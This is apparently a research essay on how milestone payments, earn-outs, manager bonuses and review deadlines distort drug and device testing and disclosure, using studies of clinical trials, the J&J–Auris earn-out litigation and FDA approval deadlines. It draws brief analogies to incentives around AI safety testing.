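The 3.4-point rise for the largest companies could easily be due to chance, unlike the 18.4-point rise for the others. The smaller companies were less selective about which drugs they took to phase III, especially after weak phase II results, but their phase III results were nearly as favourable as those of the largest companies. This contrast held across 56 definitions of a large company. Selection explained between 19% and 44% of the rise for smaller companies, and between 57% and 101% for larger ones.

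Financial dependence could explain the difference, but the study measured only the size of companies, not their contracts, their cash or whether their next funding depended on the trial. "Small" also meant every company outside the ten largest by revenue, including some with billions of dollars in sales and no need for venture capital. Smaller companies may also have less reputation to lose, as Adda and colleagues suggest, and they comply less well with reporting rules. The results are consistent with companies hiding bad results under financial pressure, but also with small companies being careless about paperwork, especially when the results are bad.

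Nobody could repeat this analysis for AI safety tests. Developers have no comparable duty to register a test before they run it, so outsiders cannot count the missing results.

### Changing the trial instead of the result

A company can also improve its chances before the first patient enrols. It can compare its drug with a placebo instead of the best existing treatment, choose an outcome that responds quickly, such as the size of a tumour, or recruit more patients. For a trial with two equal groups, the expected z-score is roughly

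z = (d / s) × √(n / 2),

where d is the true difference between the treatments, s is how much patients' outcomes vary and n is the number of patients in each group. If d is a fifth of s, a trial with 50 patients in each group has an expected z-score of 1. With 200 in each group it is 2, just above the threshold, although the drug has not changed.

The method used by Adda and colleagues assumes that a drug's expected z-score in phase III equals that of a similar phase II trial. But phase III trials are usually larger, which raises the expected z-score of a drug that works, so trial size could be an innocent explanation for part of the gap they could not explain. Selection has the opposite effect. Companies continue with drugs that looked good in phase II, some of which were only lucky, so scores should tend to fall in the next trial. How far these two effects cancel out is unclear, and the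 balance may differ between large and small companies.

Publicly funded trials provide some evidence on the choice of outcomes and comparators. The Incidental Economist's *Pre-registration of clinical trials is associated with fewer positive findings* quotes a study of large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. After 2000, when all of the institute's large trials were registered before publication, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. The proportion of trials using placebos rather than active treatments had not changed, so tougher comparators do not explain the fall.

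Registration makes it harder to replace a disappointing primary outcome with a better one afterwards, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Better standard care may also account for some of it, because good care is harder for a new treatment to improve on. Trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to report a benefit than the others, so researchers evidently have reasons to want a positive result even when no company's funding depends on it.

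*Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, by Decker and Ottaviani, re-examined the registry's p-values and found a significant upward jump at the threshold among drug trials that sponsors had not registered in advance. Sponsors who fail to register on time may be less careful anyway, so this does not prove that registration improves behaviour. Neither study tests whether a company running out of money chooses an easier comparison or a smaller trial.

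### Young companies that continue with weak drugs

Guedj and Scharfstein looked more directly at companies' finances. They followed 235 cancer drugs that public companies took into phase I trials between 1990 and 2002, and compared mature companies with young ones, defined as those with annual revenue of $30 million or less.

Their theory is that the managers of a young company lose more than shareholders do when its only drug fails, because their jobs and expertise depend on it. Managers who cared only about the company's value would start phase II if

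pX − I ≥ A,

where p is the chance of success, X is what success would be worth, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the drug would fetch if the company stopped. A manager who personally values continuing at b will go ahead if pX − I + b ≥ A. For example, if X is $200 million, I is $24 million and A is $6 million, a disinterested manager would need a 15% chance of success. With a personal benefit worth $10 million, 10% would be enough.

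Young companies started phase II more readily, taking 61.4% of their drugs there within two years, compared with 45.3% for mature companies. Their drugs then did worse, with tumours shrinking in about 6% of patients, half the rate for mature companies' drugs. Young companies took only 13.6% of their phase II drugs on to phase III within three years, compared with 34.9% for mature companies.

Surprisingly, young companies with less than $30 million in cash behaved much like mature ones, while those with more went ahead with three-quarters of their drugs and had almost no success.

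| Company | Phase I drugs taken into phase II within two years | Phase II drugs taken into phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Mature | 63 of 139 (45.3%) | 22 of 63 (34.9%) |
| Young, less cash | 28 of 55 (50.9%) | 7 of 28 (25.0%) |
| Young, more cash | 31 of 41 (75.6%) | 1 of 31 (3.2%) |

Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers who are short of cash are more restrained, because outsiders will not fund a trial that looks wasteful. Their finding is evidence for staged funding, at least where the investor sees honest results.

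They tested several other explanations. The young companies' drugs were no more novel on average and did not sell better. Their successful drugs earned an average of $108 million in their third year on the market, compared with $204 million for the mature companies' drugs, so the prospect of a larger payoff does not seem to explain the young companies' gambles. Young companies had alliances with large pharmaceutical companies for 62.5% of their drugs, but the alliances made little difference to how often the young companies continued, so a large partner evidently does not guarantee a stricter decision.

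Reluctance to stop cannot fully explain these results, however. A company that carries extra weak drugs into phase II lowers its success rate there, but it should still take the same share of its original drugs to phase III. Mature companies took 22 of their original 139 drugs (16%) to phase III within these time limits, while the young companies with more cash took 1 of 41 (2%). The young companies' drugs were probably worse from the start, or something else slowed them down. Investors may also have given the most money to companies with exciting but unproven science, in which case the cash did not cause the bad decisions. With only 41 drugs in this group, a few different outcomes would change the comparison considerably.

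### Bonuses for reaching the next phase

Few studies observe milestone payments directly, but Da Rin and colleagues did so inside large drug companies, using the annual reports and shareholder documents of 42 of the largest. The share of these companies that linked managers' pay to research goals rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. The goals often involved moving a certain number of drugs into the next phase, and they determined about a quarter of variable pay at the companies that used them.

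They then examined 3,802 drug projects from 2006 to 2020, comparing drugs that companies had invented themselves with drugs they had licensed from others. The overall success rate was 5.3% for internal drugs and 13.6% for licensed ones. In phase II, most of the gap came from companies that paid research bonuses. Annual bonuses had a larger effect than long-term share awards, as one would expect if managers were trying to meet that year's target.

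The bonuses did no clear harm in phases I and III. Da Rin and colleagues argue that managers know more than their superiors about a drug's prospects when it enters phase II, and that so many drugs fail there that nobody gets blamed for one more failure. By phase III there is much more evidence, and the expense attracts scrutiny. AI developers' staff also know far more than their boards or investors about how hard testers tried to find safety problems, so a bonus for launching a model by a certain date could have an effect similar to the one in phase II.

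The researchers checked whether companies had introduced bonuses because their phase II results were already getting worse. They compared companies that adopted bonuses with companies that never did, for up to seven years before and after adoption. The gap between internal and licensed drugs showed no clear trend before adoption and widened afterwards. The number of internal projects also grew from a median of six, by about one after four years and two after nine.

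Two other explanations are partly right. Companies choose promising drugs to license, and they find it harder to abandon a licensed drug for purely commercial reasons. But companies with bonuses were no better at choosing drugs than companies without them, and the phase II result held when the researchers excluded drugs that companies had dropped for commercial reasons. The study is strong evidence, but it was not an experiment. Companies chose whether to adopt bonuses, and those that did may have changed their strategy at the same time.

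Companies have noticed the problem themselves. Hal Barron, then head of research at GSK, said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." AstraZeneca reviewed 28 of its drugs that had failed in phase II because they did not work, and found that five had entered phase II on weak clinical evidence. It suspected that targets for the number of projects had encouraged teams to advance drugs.

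Licensed drugs often carry milestone payments too, but they did not have the same problem. One likely reason is that the company deciding whether to continue also has to pay. A licence buyer that approves a weak drug owes a milestone payment, whereas a manager who does so earns a bonus. A safety milestone is therefore less dangerous when the person judging the test has to make the payment than when that person receives it.

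### Hurried deals and impatient investors

Pressure can also affect buyers. *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (Hermosilla, 2020) describes what 20 of the largest drug companies did after roughly 400 phase III failures between 2000 and 2015. Licensing is a quick way to replace a failed drug, and the companies' licensing activity about doubled in the year after a failure. Drugs they licensed in that year were about 10% less likely to reach the market than drugs they licensed at other times.

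The exact date of a failure is close to random, so companies probably had not already planned these licensing deals. In the 2018 version of the research, Hermosilla matched similar cases with a machine-learning method and got a smaller figure. Among companies that reacted, a failure raised the chance of licensing within a year by nearly 50%. Not all companies reacted, and the drugs did worse only in some cases.

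A licence usually takes most of a year or longer to arrange, so a company in a hurry has to save time somewhere. The published paper, *Rushed Innovation*, points to the last steps of the process and the quality of the contracts. Weaker checks on the drug may also have contributed, though the study did not observe those checks. The best drugs may also have been taken already, so that a company buying more than usual had to accept worse ones. Either way, an investor or acquirer under time pressure may do a poor job of protecting a safety test, even when it will bear the loss.

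Venture capitalists can also distort the choice of trials by delaying good projects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does VC Activism Backfire in Startup Experimentation?*, tracked drug projects at start-ups using about 85,000 quarterly observations. Venture firms with fewer companies in their portfolios were more closely involved in each, but the projects they backed moved more slowly. A project's chance of advancing in a given quarter was usually about 1.3%, and it was 0.58 percentage points higher when the venture firm's portfolio was one standard deviation larger.

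Large venture firms might attract better start-ups. To account for this, the researchers looked at what happened after some state pension funds adopted environmental principles for their investments, a change that had little to do with biotech. Venture firms that managed the funds' money cut back on polluting businesses, which left them with smaller and more concentrated portfolios. Drug projects the firms already owned then slowed down.

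When these investors' projects ended, the stated reason was more often a change of priorities than bad results or a lack of money. The slowdown was concentrated in early projects and in diseases that require long trials. Li and colleagues think the investors wanted evidence of success before they had to sell their shares, and wanted to stop companies they owned from competing with each other. The study has no data on tranches or the quality of trials, but its findings suggest that an investor with influence over a testing programme may favour tests that produce good news soon over a long search for rare hazards.

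### Forcing companies to report failures

Selective reporting is easier to prevent if the law requires companies to publish every result. The United States was slow to require this. The US trial registry opened to the public in 2000, and in 2005 leading medical journals began to require registration at the start of a trial. A 2007 law required companies to submit some results and allowed fines of $10,000 a day, but its rules were vague and the authorities did not enforce them. It also exempted trials of drugs that the FDA never approved, so companies could keep secret the failures that investors and rivals most needed to know about.

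A new regulation, the Final Rule, removed that exemption for trials that finished collecting their main data on or after 18 January 2017. Companies also had to describe exactly how and when they measured each outcome, and to submit the full protocol and statistical analysis plan. Outsiders can use these documents to check whether a company changed its test after seeing the data.

Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025) found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that the share of companies' phase II trials with published results two years after completion rose from 68% to 78% afterwards. Most of the increase came from unsuccessful or inconclusive trials, whose reporting rate rose from 60% to 75%. The rate for successful trials rose from 85% to 92%.

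The timing makes it likely that the rule was responsible. For the first year after completing a trial, companies reported results at almost the same rate as before the rule. Then, around the one-year deadline, they reported a large batch of unsuccessful results. They still published successes sooner, and a quarter of the failures remained unreported after two years, so the rule reduced selective reporting without ending it.

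Trials also became slower after the rule. The median phase II trial took about 900 days, up from 700. The share of phase I trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight. Fewer sites usually mean slower recruitment, so the drop is one of the few signs that disclosure rules can affect how a trial is designed as well as how it is reported.

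Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from each other. If a rival must publish its result soon, a company can save the cost of a trial by waiting to see whether a similar drug works. After 2017, companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, a pattern that did not exist before. The other findings are simple before-and-after comparisons, so rising costs or new technology could also have slowed trials. The pandemic may also have affected some of the later trials.

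Delaying a trial can spare patients a useless drug if the company learns from a rival's failure in the meantime. In a later version of the paper, Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show that full disclosure can still be worse for society than partial disclosure if delay keeps a valuable treatment from patients. The case for delay is stronger with AI safety tests, because a developer that waits to learn about a hazard before releasing a model may prevent harm. But a developer could also put off its own testing, hoping a competitor will pay to find the problem first.

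Investors also used the new information. Gu (2025), in *Mandatory Disclosure of Innovation Failure and VC Investment*, found that after a company disclosed a failed trial, start-ups working on a different kind of treatment for the same disease became 3.1 percentage points more likely to receive venture capital than start-ups working on other diseases. That was an increase of about 46% relative to the average. Disclosed successes had no such effect. After failures, companies also registered more trials of treatments that nobody had tried for that disease, and venture capitalists' new investments did better than usual.

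Gu argues that a published failure reduces investors' uncertainty about the remaining approaches. A simpler explanation is that the start-ups had one fewer competitor. The effect was stronger in markets with few competitors, but both explanations predict that. Gu also looked at trials from before the rule that had ended without a published result or follow-up, many of which had presumably failed. Investment did not rise after these trials, so venture capitalists do not seem to have learned about failures through private contacts.

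The results of a company's failed drug trials are useful to its rivals and their investors, so the company has a commercial reason to keep them secret even if it has done nothing wrong. An AI developer whose safety method failed a test would probably have the same reason for secrecy. A developer that published such failures alone would help competitors that published nothing, but if a rule required the whole industry to publish them, it would also learn from its competitors' failures.

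## Johnson and Johnson and Auris: device payments tied to FDA clearance

A company that runs a drug trial usually wants it to succeed. But a company that buys a medical-device maker can have an interest in the device not being cleared, if clearance means it owes the sellers an extra payment, called an earn-out. After the takeover, the buyer also controls the budget, the engineers and the application to the regulator.

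Johnson & Johnson (J&J), an American healthcare company, bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion in cash and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones, eight of which were FDA clearances. The robots reached none of them on time, and a representative of Auris's former shareholders sued.

Will (2024), the trial judge in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, heard 32 witnesses over ten days and had 6,209 exhibits, including executives' emails. Outsiders rarely get such good evidence of how a payer thinks about a milestone.

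### The clearances J&J agreed to pay for

Auris's founder, Frederic Moll, had earlier founded Intuitive Surgical, whose da Vinci robot leads the market. J&J was developing a competing robot called Verb, which had fallen well behind schedule by 2017. Auris had two robots. Monarch steers a flexible tube through the lungs to find and sample possible cancers, and the FDA had already cleared it for that use. iPlatform, a six-armed robot for abdominal surgery, was still a prototype and a potential rival to Verb.

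The FDA has several routes to market for devices. For 510(k) clearance, a maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. De Novo review is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no suitable predicate, and it usually requires more data than 510(k). Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for high-risk devices. The FDA's target for a decision is 90 days for 510(k) and 150 for De Novo.

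Once a new device has passed De Novo review, it can serve as its own predicate, so its maker can use 510(k) to add procedures. Makers of surgical robots therefore tend to begin with a basic version that performs a few simple procedures. This builds a safety record and makes the FDA less likely to demand premarket approval later, as LeGrow (2026) explains in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*.

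The Auris deal also tied milestone payments to FDA clearance. J&J would pay $400 million if iPlatform won 510(k) clearance for one upper and one lower abdominal operation by the end of 2021, and $150 million for each of five harder kinds of procedure cleared by the end of 2023. It would pay a total of $200 million for two Monarch clearances, and another $1 billion depended on sales.

Auris made some of these tests easier during the negotiations. J&J had proposed clearance for "general surgery", which would have required evidence from the most complex operation in that category, but Auris insisted on simpler procedures. Auris also changed a Monarch milestone from destroying lung tissue to destroying soft tissue, because it believed the new wording would not require clinical testing. This was ordinary bargaining, and the FDA would still have decided what evidence it needed. In AI, where there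 may be no such regulator, a developer could weaken a safety test in the same way during contract negotiations.

J&J also promised Auris that it would put as much effort into the regulatory milestones as it usually put into its own "priority" devices. In deciding how much effort to make, J&J could consider ten factors, including safety and expected profit, but it could not take any action "based on taking into account the cost" of an earn-out payment. Buyers more commonly promise only not to act for the purpose of avoiding payment, and a breach of that promise is harder for a seller to prove.

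### A contest between two robots

The takeover closed on 1 April 2019. Four days later Peter Shen, J&J's head of device research, drafted a plan to compare iPlatform with Verb. J&J had capped its robotics budget at $500–600 million a year, and Auris's staff feared that J&J would drop whichever robot lost.

Eight surgeons tried seven procedures. Most of them had experience with Verb but had never used iPlatform, whose prototype was only months old. Shen told Auris that the system did not need to be "dressed up". Auris nevertheless largely suspended its normal development work to prepare, and diverted more than 80 people to support 25 days of lab work. Its engineers patched the prototype with what their leader called "Band-Aids, duct tape, and baling wire". The surgeons completed every procedure with iPlatform, and J&J preferred it to Verb, but Auris later had to undo the shortcuts.

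The patching resembles the window dressing that economists describe in venture finance. No milestone payment depended directly on the contest, but the team believed its project depended on it. Will treated the workarounds as a cause of delay rather than an attempt to deceive. Still, the surgeons rated a robot that its engineers had patched for the contest. An AI team that had to pass a test to keep its funding would have a similar reason to fix whatever the test measured and leave deeper problems for later.

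J&J then decided to combine the robots by adding Verb's control console and other parts to iPlatform. It also moved more than 200 Verb employees to the iPlatform team to work on the robot that had just beaten theirs. Within a year, every engineer on iPlatform's original clinical engineering team had left.

### How the savings entered the decision

J&J's managers recommended the combined robot to its chief executive, Alex Gorsky, in September 2019. An internal presentation gave a launch date of 2024, a year later than without the combination. Gorsky asked why the combined project was worth less than the two robots separately. The chief financial officer explained that the lower figure assumed J&J would pay all the Auris milestones. Ashley McEvoy, who ran the device business, then told Gorsky that the valuation improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment". Gorsky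 approved the next steps.

J&J stood to save a large sum if the milestones were missed. Before the takeover, it had put the chance of reaching iPlatform's $400 million milestone at 85%, and each of the $150 million milestones at 75%. On those estimates, it could expect to pay about $900 million of the possible $1.15 billion. If the FDA cleared iPlatform a month after a deadline, J&J would owe nothing for that milestone but could still sell the robot.

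J&J's staff also became careful about what they wrote down. In text messages, employees worried that a presentation showing the delay could be "used against us in litigation". A large contingent payment can discourage people from recording bad news, even inside the company that would save money by not having to pay.

Will found that J&J had broken its promise not to take the cost of earn-outs into account. The sellers could establish this without proving that J&J caused the delay to avoid paying. The emails show that the savings made the combined robot look more attractive, but not that they were the main reason J&J chose it. J&J had spent years on Verb and wanted something to show for its money, and its budget made it hard to develop two robots at once. It would have had both reasons to combine the robots even without an earn-out. Gorsky could have explained his reasoning, but he declined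 to attend the trial, and his phone had automatically deleted messages that might have been relevant. Will considered the deletion negligent, but not deliberate or reckless.

The two sides also disagreed about which operations iPlatform should attempt first. Moll wanted the FDA to clear a basic version for simple procedures, while J&J insisted on gastric bypass, a more complex operation that would help it sell instruments. Shen complained that the milestone incentives "may not drive the right behaviors". His concern was reasonable because the sellers would be paid for clearance whether or not surgeons later wanted the robot. But J&J had started with simple operations for Velys, its own orthopaedic robot, and Will concluded that this approach was safer as well as faster, so in this case the milestones rewarded a cautious way of introducing a new device.

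### The FDA closes the 510(k) route

In August 2019, in a discussion about Verb, the FDA told J&J that it would no longer accept new surgical robots through 510(k) because they had become too complex to compare with existing devices. It said the same about iPlatform a month later. In January 2020, the FDA confirmed that iPlatform could use De Novo review, which J&J's team considered good news because the alternative was premarket approval.

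The difference between the 510(k) and De Novo pathways was small for iPlatform. The FDA had already asked for clinical data under 510(k), so De Novo would not add the testing that often makes that pathway slower. J&J's staff estimated that the change would delay Verb by about two months. iPlatform's schedule included a five-month buffer before its first deadline.

In April 2020, J&J nevertheless reduced the value of the iPlatform milestones in its accounts to zero. Together with similar changes to the sales milestones, this produced an accounting profit of $983.6 million. In an internal memo, J&J gave the FDA's change of route as the reason. J&J still had to pay if iPlatform reached a milestone. However, it also gave employees new bonus targets, which moved the date for the first clearance to the end of 2023, two years after the contract's deadline. By the end of 2021, J&J had shelved iPlatform.

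In court, J&J argued that the robot would have failed anyway because its arms could collide and become hot to the touch, and its software was sometimes unstable. J&J also pointed to the more than $2.25 billion it had spent on what it called the Auris programme between 2019 and 2022. Will was not persuaded by the spending, because it included work on Verb and $89 million in legal fees, and a third of it came after J&J had abandoned iPlatform. She also doubted the technical explanation, because J&J had examined the robot before buying it, had cited only the FDA's decision when it wrote down the milestones, and began searching its old files for technical flaws after the lawsuit started.

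Surgeons had completed many of the relevant procedures on cadavers with good results, which supports Will's conclusion. But several witnesses who defended the robot had a financial interest in the case, and J&J did not produce records for hundreds of lab sessions. Will treated the missing records as neutral. Because J&J stopped before the FDA could rule on iPlatform, nobody can be sure it would have received clearance.

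### A patient's death that J&J did not mention

The case also involved a failure to disclose safety information before the takeover. One $100 million Monarch milestone depended on NeuWave FLEX, a J&J catheter that destroys tissue with microwaves. A J&J subsidiary was testing the catheter on lung lesions in a ten-patient study, and a participant died on 4 December 2018, some weeks after treatment. The FDA soon began an on-site inspection to find out whether J&J had needed its permission to start the study.

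J&J's negotiators learned of the death on 14 January 2019 and asked whether it would affect the value of Auris. Ten days later, Gorsky told Moll that the $100 million milestone was so certain that J&J effectively regarded it as part of the upfront price. He did not mention the death or the investigation. Two days after the takeover closed, the FDA told J&J in a letter that the study had posed a significant risk and that J&J should have asked for permission first. A new study and approval could take several years. Moll learned of the death only around this time.

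In its defence, J&J pointed out that its team had still considered the milestone achievable by the end of 2022. Will replied that "achievable" is very different from effectively certain. J&J's own valuation model gave the milestone an 85% chance. She found that J&J had committed fraud by actively concealing material facts, and that without the concealment Auris would have demanded more money upfront. She valued Auris's loss at about $61 million, the average of the two sides' valuations after adjusting for risk and the wait for payment.

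No court found that J&J had falsified a safety test, and Will did not find that the catheter caused the death. The FDA knew about the death and was investigating it, but J&J did not tell the people who were deciding whether to accept a payment that depended on the catheter. Reporting an accident to a regulator therefore does not ensure that the other party to a contract will hear about it. An AI developer could face a similar problem if a milestone required a secure deployment on the payer's own cloud. The payer might know about a recent break-in that the developer had not heard about, and would have a similar reason to stay silent while they negotiated the price.

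J&J handled the catheter more responsibly after the takeover. It met with the FDA several times, completed animal studies and obtained conditional permission for a new trial in November 2021. The permission came too late for the 2022 deadline, but Will found that J&J had made reasonable efforts and could not control the FDA's demands. J&J's promise to pursue the milestones did not require it to rush a device with an unresolved safety problem.

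### What survived the appeal

In September 2024, Will awarded the former shareholders over $1 billion, including some interest. She did not award the full earn-outs, because nobody had expected every milestone to succeed. For iPlatform's first milestone, J&J had estimated an 85% chance of success and Auris's advisers 65%. The average was 75%, which made the $400 million milestone worth $300 million. *Strategic Earnout Drafting Implications from Delaware Supreme Court in J&J/Auris* (Java, 2026) gives the same figure for that part of the award.

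The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously removed this $300 million on 12 January 2026 (Stempel, 2026). The contract required 510(k) clearance, which was no longer available for iPlatform's first operations. Will had relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which lets a court fill a gap in a contract when something unforeseeable happens. She reasoned that both sides had simply wanted FDA approval and would have accepted De Novo if they had thought of it.

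LeGrow, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, held that the contract had no gap to fill. It repeatedly specified 510(k) and placed the risk of regulatory changes on Auris's shareholders. The FDA had also signalled publicly that it might change its approach to 510(k). Will looked at what the parties had expected, whereas LeGrow looked at what they could have anticipated and negotiated over. The sellers lost under LeGrow's test because the parties could easily have added "or De Novo" to the contract.

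The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors* gives J&J some support for treating the routes as different. It summarises the group's argument that they involve very different risks, costs and timing. That may be true of devices in general, but the trial evidence showed little difference for iPlatform. The sellers lost $300 million because of a change that J&J's regulatory staff had expected to take about two months.

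J&J also argued that it no longer had to pursue the later milestones once the first had become impossible. The court rejected this because iPlatform could have passed De Novo review and then served as the predicate for its own 510(k) clearance for the harder operations. J&J did not challenge Will's factual findings, according to *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. It relied instead on the ten factors it was allowed to consider. The court held that these factors let J&J choose among reasonable ways of reaching the milestones, but did not let it undermine the milestones for other business goals.

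| Milestone | Payment | Deadline | Result after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPlatform: one upper and one lower abdominal operation | $400 million | End of 2021 | No damages, because the contract named 510(k) |
| iPlatform: four groups of harder operations | $150 million each | End of 2023 | Damages for breach |
| iPlatform or Monarch: removing diseased tissue from the digestive tract | $150 million | End of 2023 | Damages for breach |
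| Monarch: urinary tract procedures | $100 million | End of 2020 | No breach |
| Monarch: destroying soft tissue | $100 million | End of 2022 | Reasonable efforts, but damages for fraud |
| Two sales targets | $500 million each | End of 2022 and end of 2024 | No damages, because J&J's breach was not shown to have caused the failure |

The court also upheld the fraud finding. J&J argued that the contract limited the sellers to other remedies, but the court held that only a clear promise not to rely on statements made outside the contract could block a fraud claim based on them. Auris had not made that promise, though J&J had. An AI investor that made one could lose its remedy if a developer's executive misdescribed a safety test in a meeting, so it would need the important test results written into the contract as statements of fact.

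On 26 January 2026, the trial court entered a final judgment of about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm. The total fell by less than $300 million, probably because interest on the remaining damages kept building up.

### When the payer gains from a missed milestone

This is a single, unusual dispute, so it cannot show how often buyers delay a clearance to save money. Earn-outs that buyers pay without argument do not go to trial, and neither do those too small to justify the cost of litigation. The studies of earn-outs that Will cites cover takeovers in general, so they do not show how often such delays happen with medical devices either.

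The case does show that a payer with control over the testing can cause a milestone to fail without changing any test results. It can move engineers to another project, choose a harder test or let a deadline pass. An all-or-nothing deadline makes this more tempting, because a short delay can eliminate a large payment. An AI company that bought a smaller developer would have similar powers, since it would control the computing budget and decide when outside evaluators got access.

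Court-ordered damages only partly correct this incentive. Under Will's method, a buyer that blocks a milestone and loses in court pays roughly what the milestone was worth on average, plus interest. Suppose that value is $100 million and the sellers have a 50% chance of proving their case. Ignoring interest and legal costs, the buyer can expect to pay $50 million if it blocks the milestone and $100 million if it makes an honest effort. Blocking the milestone might also reduce the buyer's revenue from the product, but that matters less if the buyer has a competing product, as J&J did.

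The milestone did not cover the FDA's new route, a separate weakness that would have existed even with a well-meaning buyer. A payer can agree to accept a substitute when a condition no longer fits. Amazon had commercial reasons to pay OpenAI before any stock market listing, but J&J had no financial reason to accept a substitute. *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, by the lawyers Holmes, Halper and colleagues, advises parties to define a milestone so that it includes alternative or successor routes.

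AI contracts need this flexibility even more, because developers rewrite their safety frameworks far more often than the FDA closes a regulatory route. Naming a version in the contract stops the developer from loosening the standard, but the milestone may become impossible to meet if the developer or a regulator replaces that version. The parties could also accept any later test that is at least as strict, but a third party would have to decide whether the new test qualifies, because the developer and the payer both have money at stake.

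## Drug approvals with a deadline attached

The deadlines in J&J's contract put no pressure on the FDA, which lost nothing when J&J missed them. But the FDA has its own deadlines, and since 1992 some of its funding has depended on meeting them. It can meet them by either approving or rejecting a drug, so its record helps show how time pressure affects an evaluator with no financial stake in the result.

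### The FDA's review clock

For decades, critics complained that the FDA was too slow to approve drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it accepted time limits. The FDA at first had 12 months from submission to review a standard drug, and Congress cut this to 10 in 1997. It had six months for a priority drug, meaning one that treats a disease with no satisfactory therapy or significantly improves on existing products.

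*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains how the fees depend on speed. The FDA had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. This resembles a completion-contingent payment with a deadline. Late reviews didn't count towards the annual target, so reviewers had much less reason to hurry once a deadline had passed. A missed deadline is obvious immediately, while the harm from a poor decision may take years to emerge, so an agency under pressure has reason to put the schedule first.

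The researchers examined 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it was about a twelfth as likely as in the sixth. There was no such peak before 1992.

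Standard drugs followed a similar pattern. Approvals peaked in the twelfth month under the first deadline and in the tenth month after Congress shortened it, although the drop after the tenth month was small enough to be due to chance. Because the peak moved with the deadline, the deadline almost certainly affected when the FDA made its decisions.

### Safety problems after approval

A decision made just before a deadline is not necessarily worse. To test whether drug approvals were, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They counted how many in each group the makers later withdrew for safety reasons and how many received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

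Of the 97 drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 (14%) had one of these problems, compared with 7 of the other 216 (3%), according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*. Researchers often express such a difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Here the odds are 14 to 83 for the drugs approved just before a deadline and 7 to 209 for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.

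The FDA said the findings were inaccurate and quickly released its own figures. These showed that makers had withdrawn slightly more of the drugs approved close to a deadline, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* quotes the agency's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, as saying that the "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and that it could always refuse approval. The researchers rechecked their figures and stood by them at first, but later corrected their data.

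With so few safety problems, small errors in the data could change the result substantially. If three of the 14 drugs with safety problems actually belonged in the other group, the odds ratio would fall from 5.0 to 2.8. But the FDA's objection has a similar weakness, because a test based on so few withdrawals could easily miss a real effect.

In their 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues examined the question again over a longer period and with more measures of harm. They used 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, but only 247 for the analysis of safety alerts, because the alerts were available only from 1996. The ranges below are calculated from their published standard errors.

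| Later event | Ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | Odds 3.27 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.92 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Maker stopped selling a dosage form | Odds 1.54 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The main finding therefore held, although the difference in discontinued dosage forms was not statistically significant. The ranges are wide, especially for withdrawals, so the study is much better evidence that a difference exists than of its size.

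### Whether riskier drugs reach the deadline

These results could have an innocent explanation. Reviewers may approve easy drugs early and spend longer on difficult ones, so the drugs they approve near the deadline would be riskier even if nobody had rushed. The FDA may also accept less evidence for urgently needed drugs, which could cause a similar problem.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for a drug's priority status, the disease it treated, how many drugs for that disease the FDA had already approved, and the company's experience. They also matched drugs approved just before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. The differences in safety remained and were broadly similar for priority and standard drugs, which makes urgency an unlikely explanation.

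The comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines. If difficulty alone explained the gap, these drugs, which took the longest, should have had the most problems and made the gap smaller.

Some drugs may still have raised doubts that no database records, so that reviewers used all the available time to examine them before approving them. Those drugs might have caused the same harm after a longer review. The painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, was approved close to a deadline. But Carpenter acknowledged that nobody could say of any single case that two more months would have made the difference. A recent review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, is similarly cautious and describes the research as evidence of a "potential link".

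Deadlines could plausibly cause harm by leaving too little time for the last stages of a review. The FDA settles the wording of a drug's label near the end, and may consult a committee of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by a government inspector, FDA staff worried that they had too little time for both. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to consult a committee once it had deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline also seemed less likely to go to a committee, but this result was significant in only one of two models.

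If haste mainly affects labels, the FDA might have included some of the later black-box warnings from the start if it had had more time. The drugs would still have deserved approval, but doctors would have known more about their dangers. An AI tester with ten business days before a launch may face the same problem when deciding which warnings and limits to put in its report.

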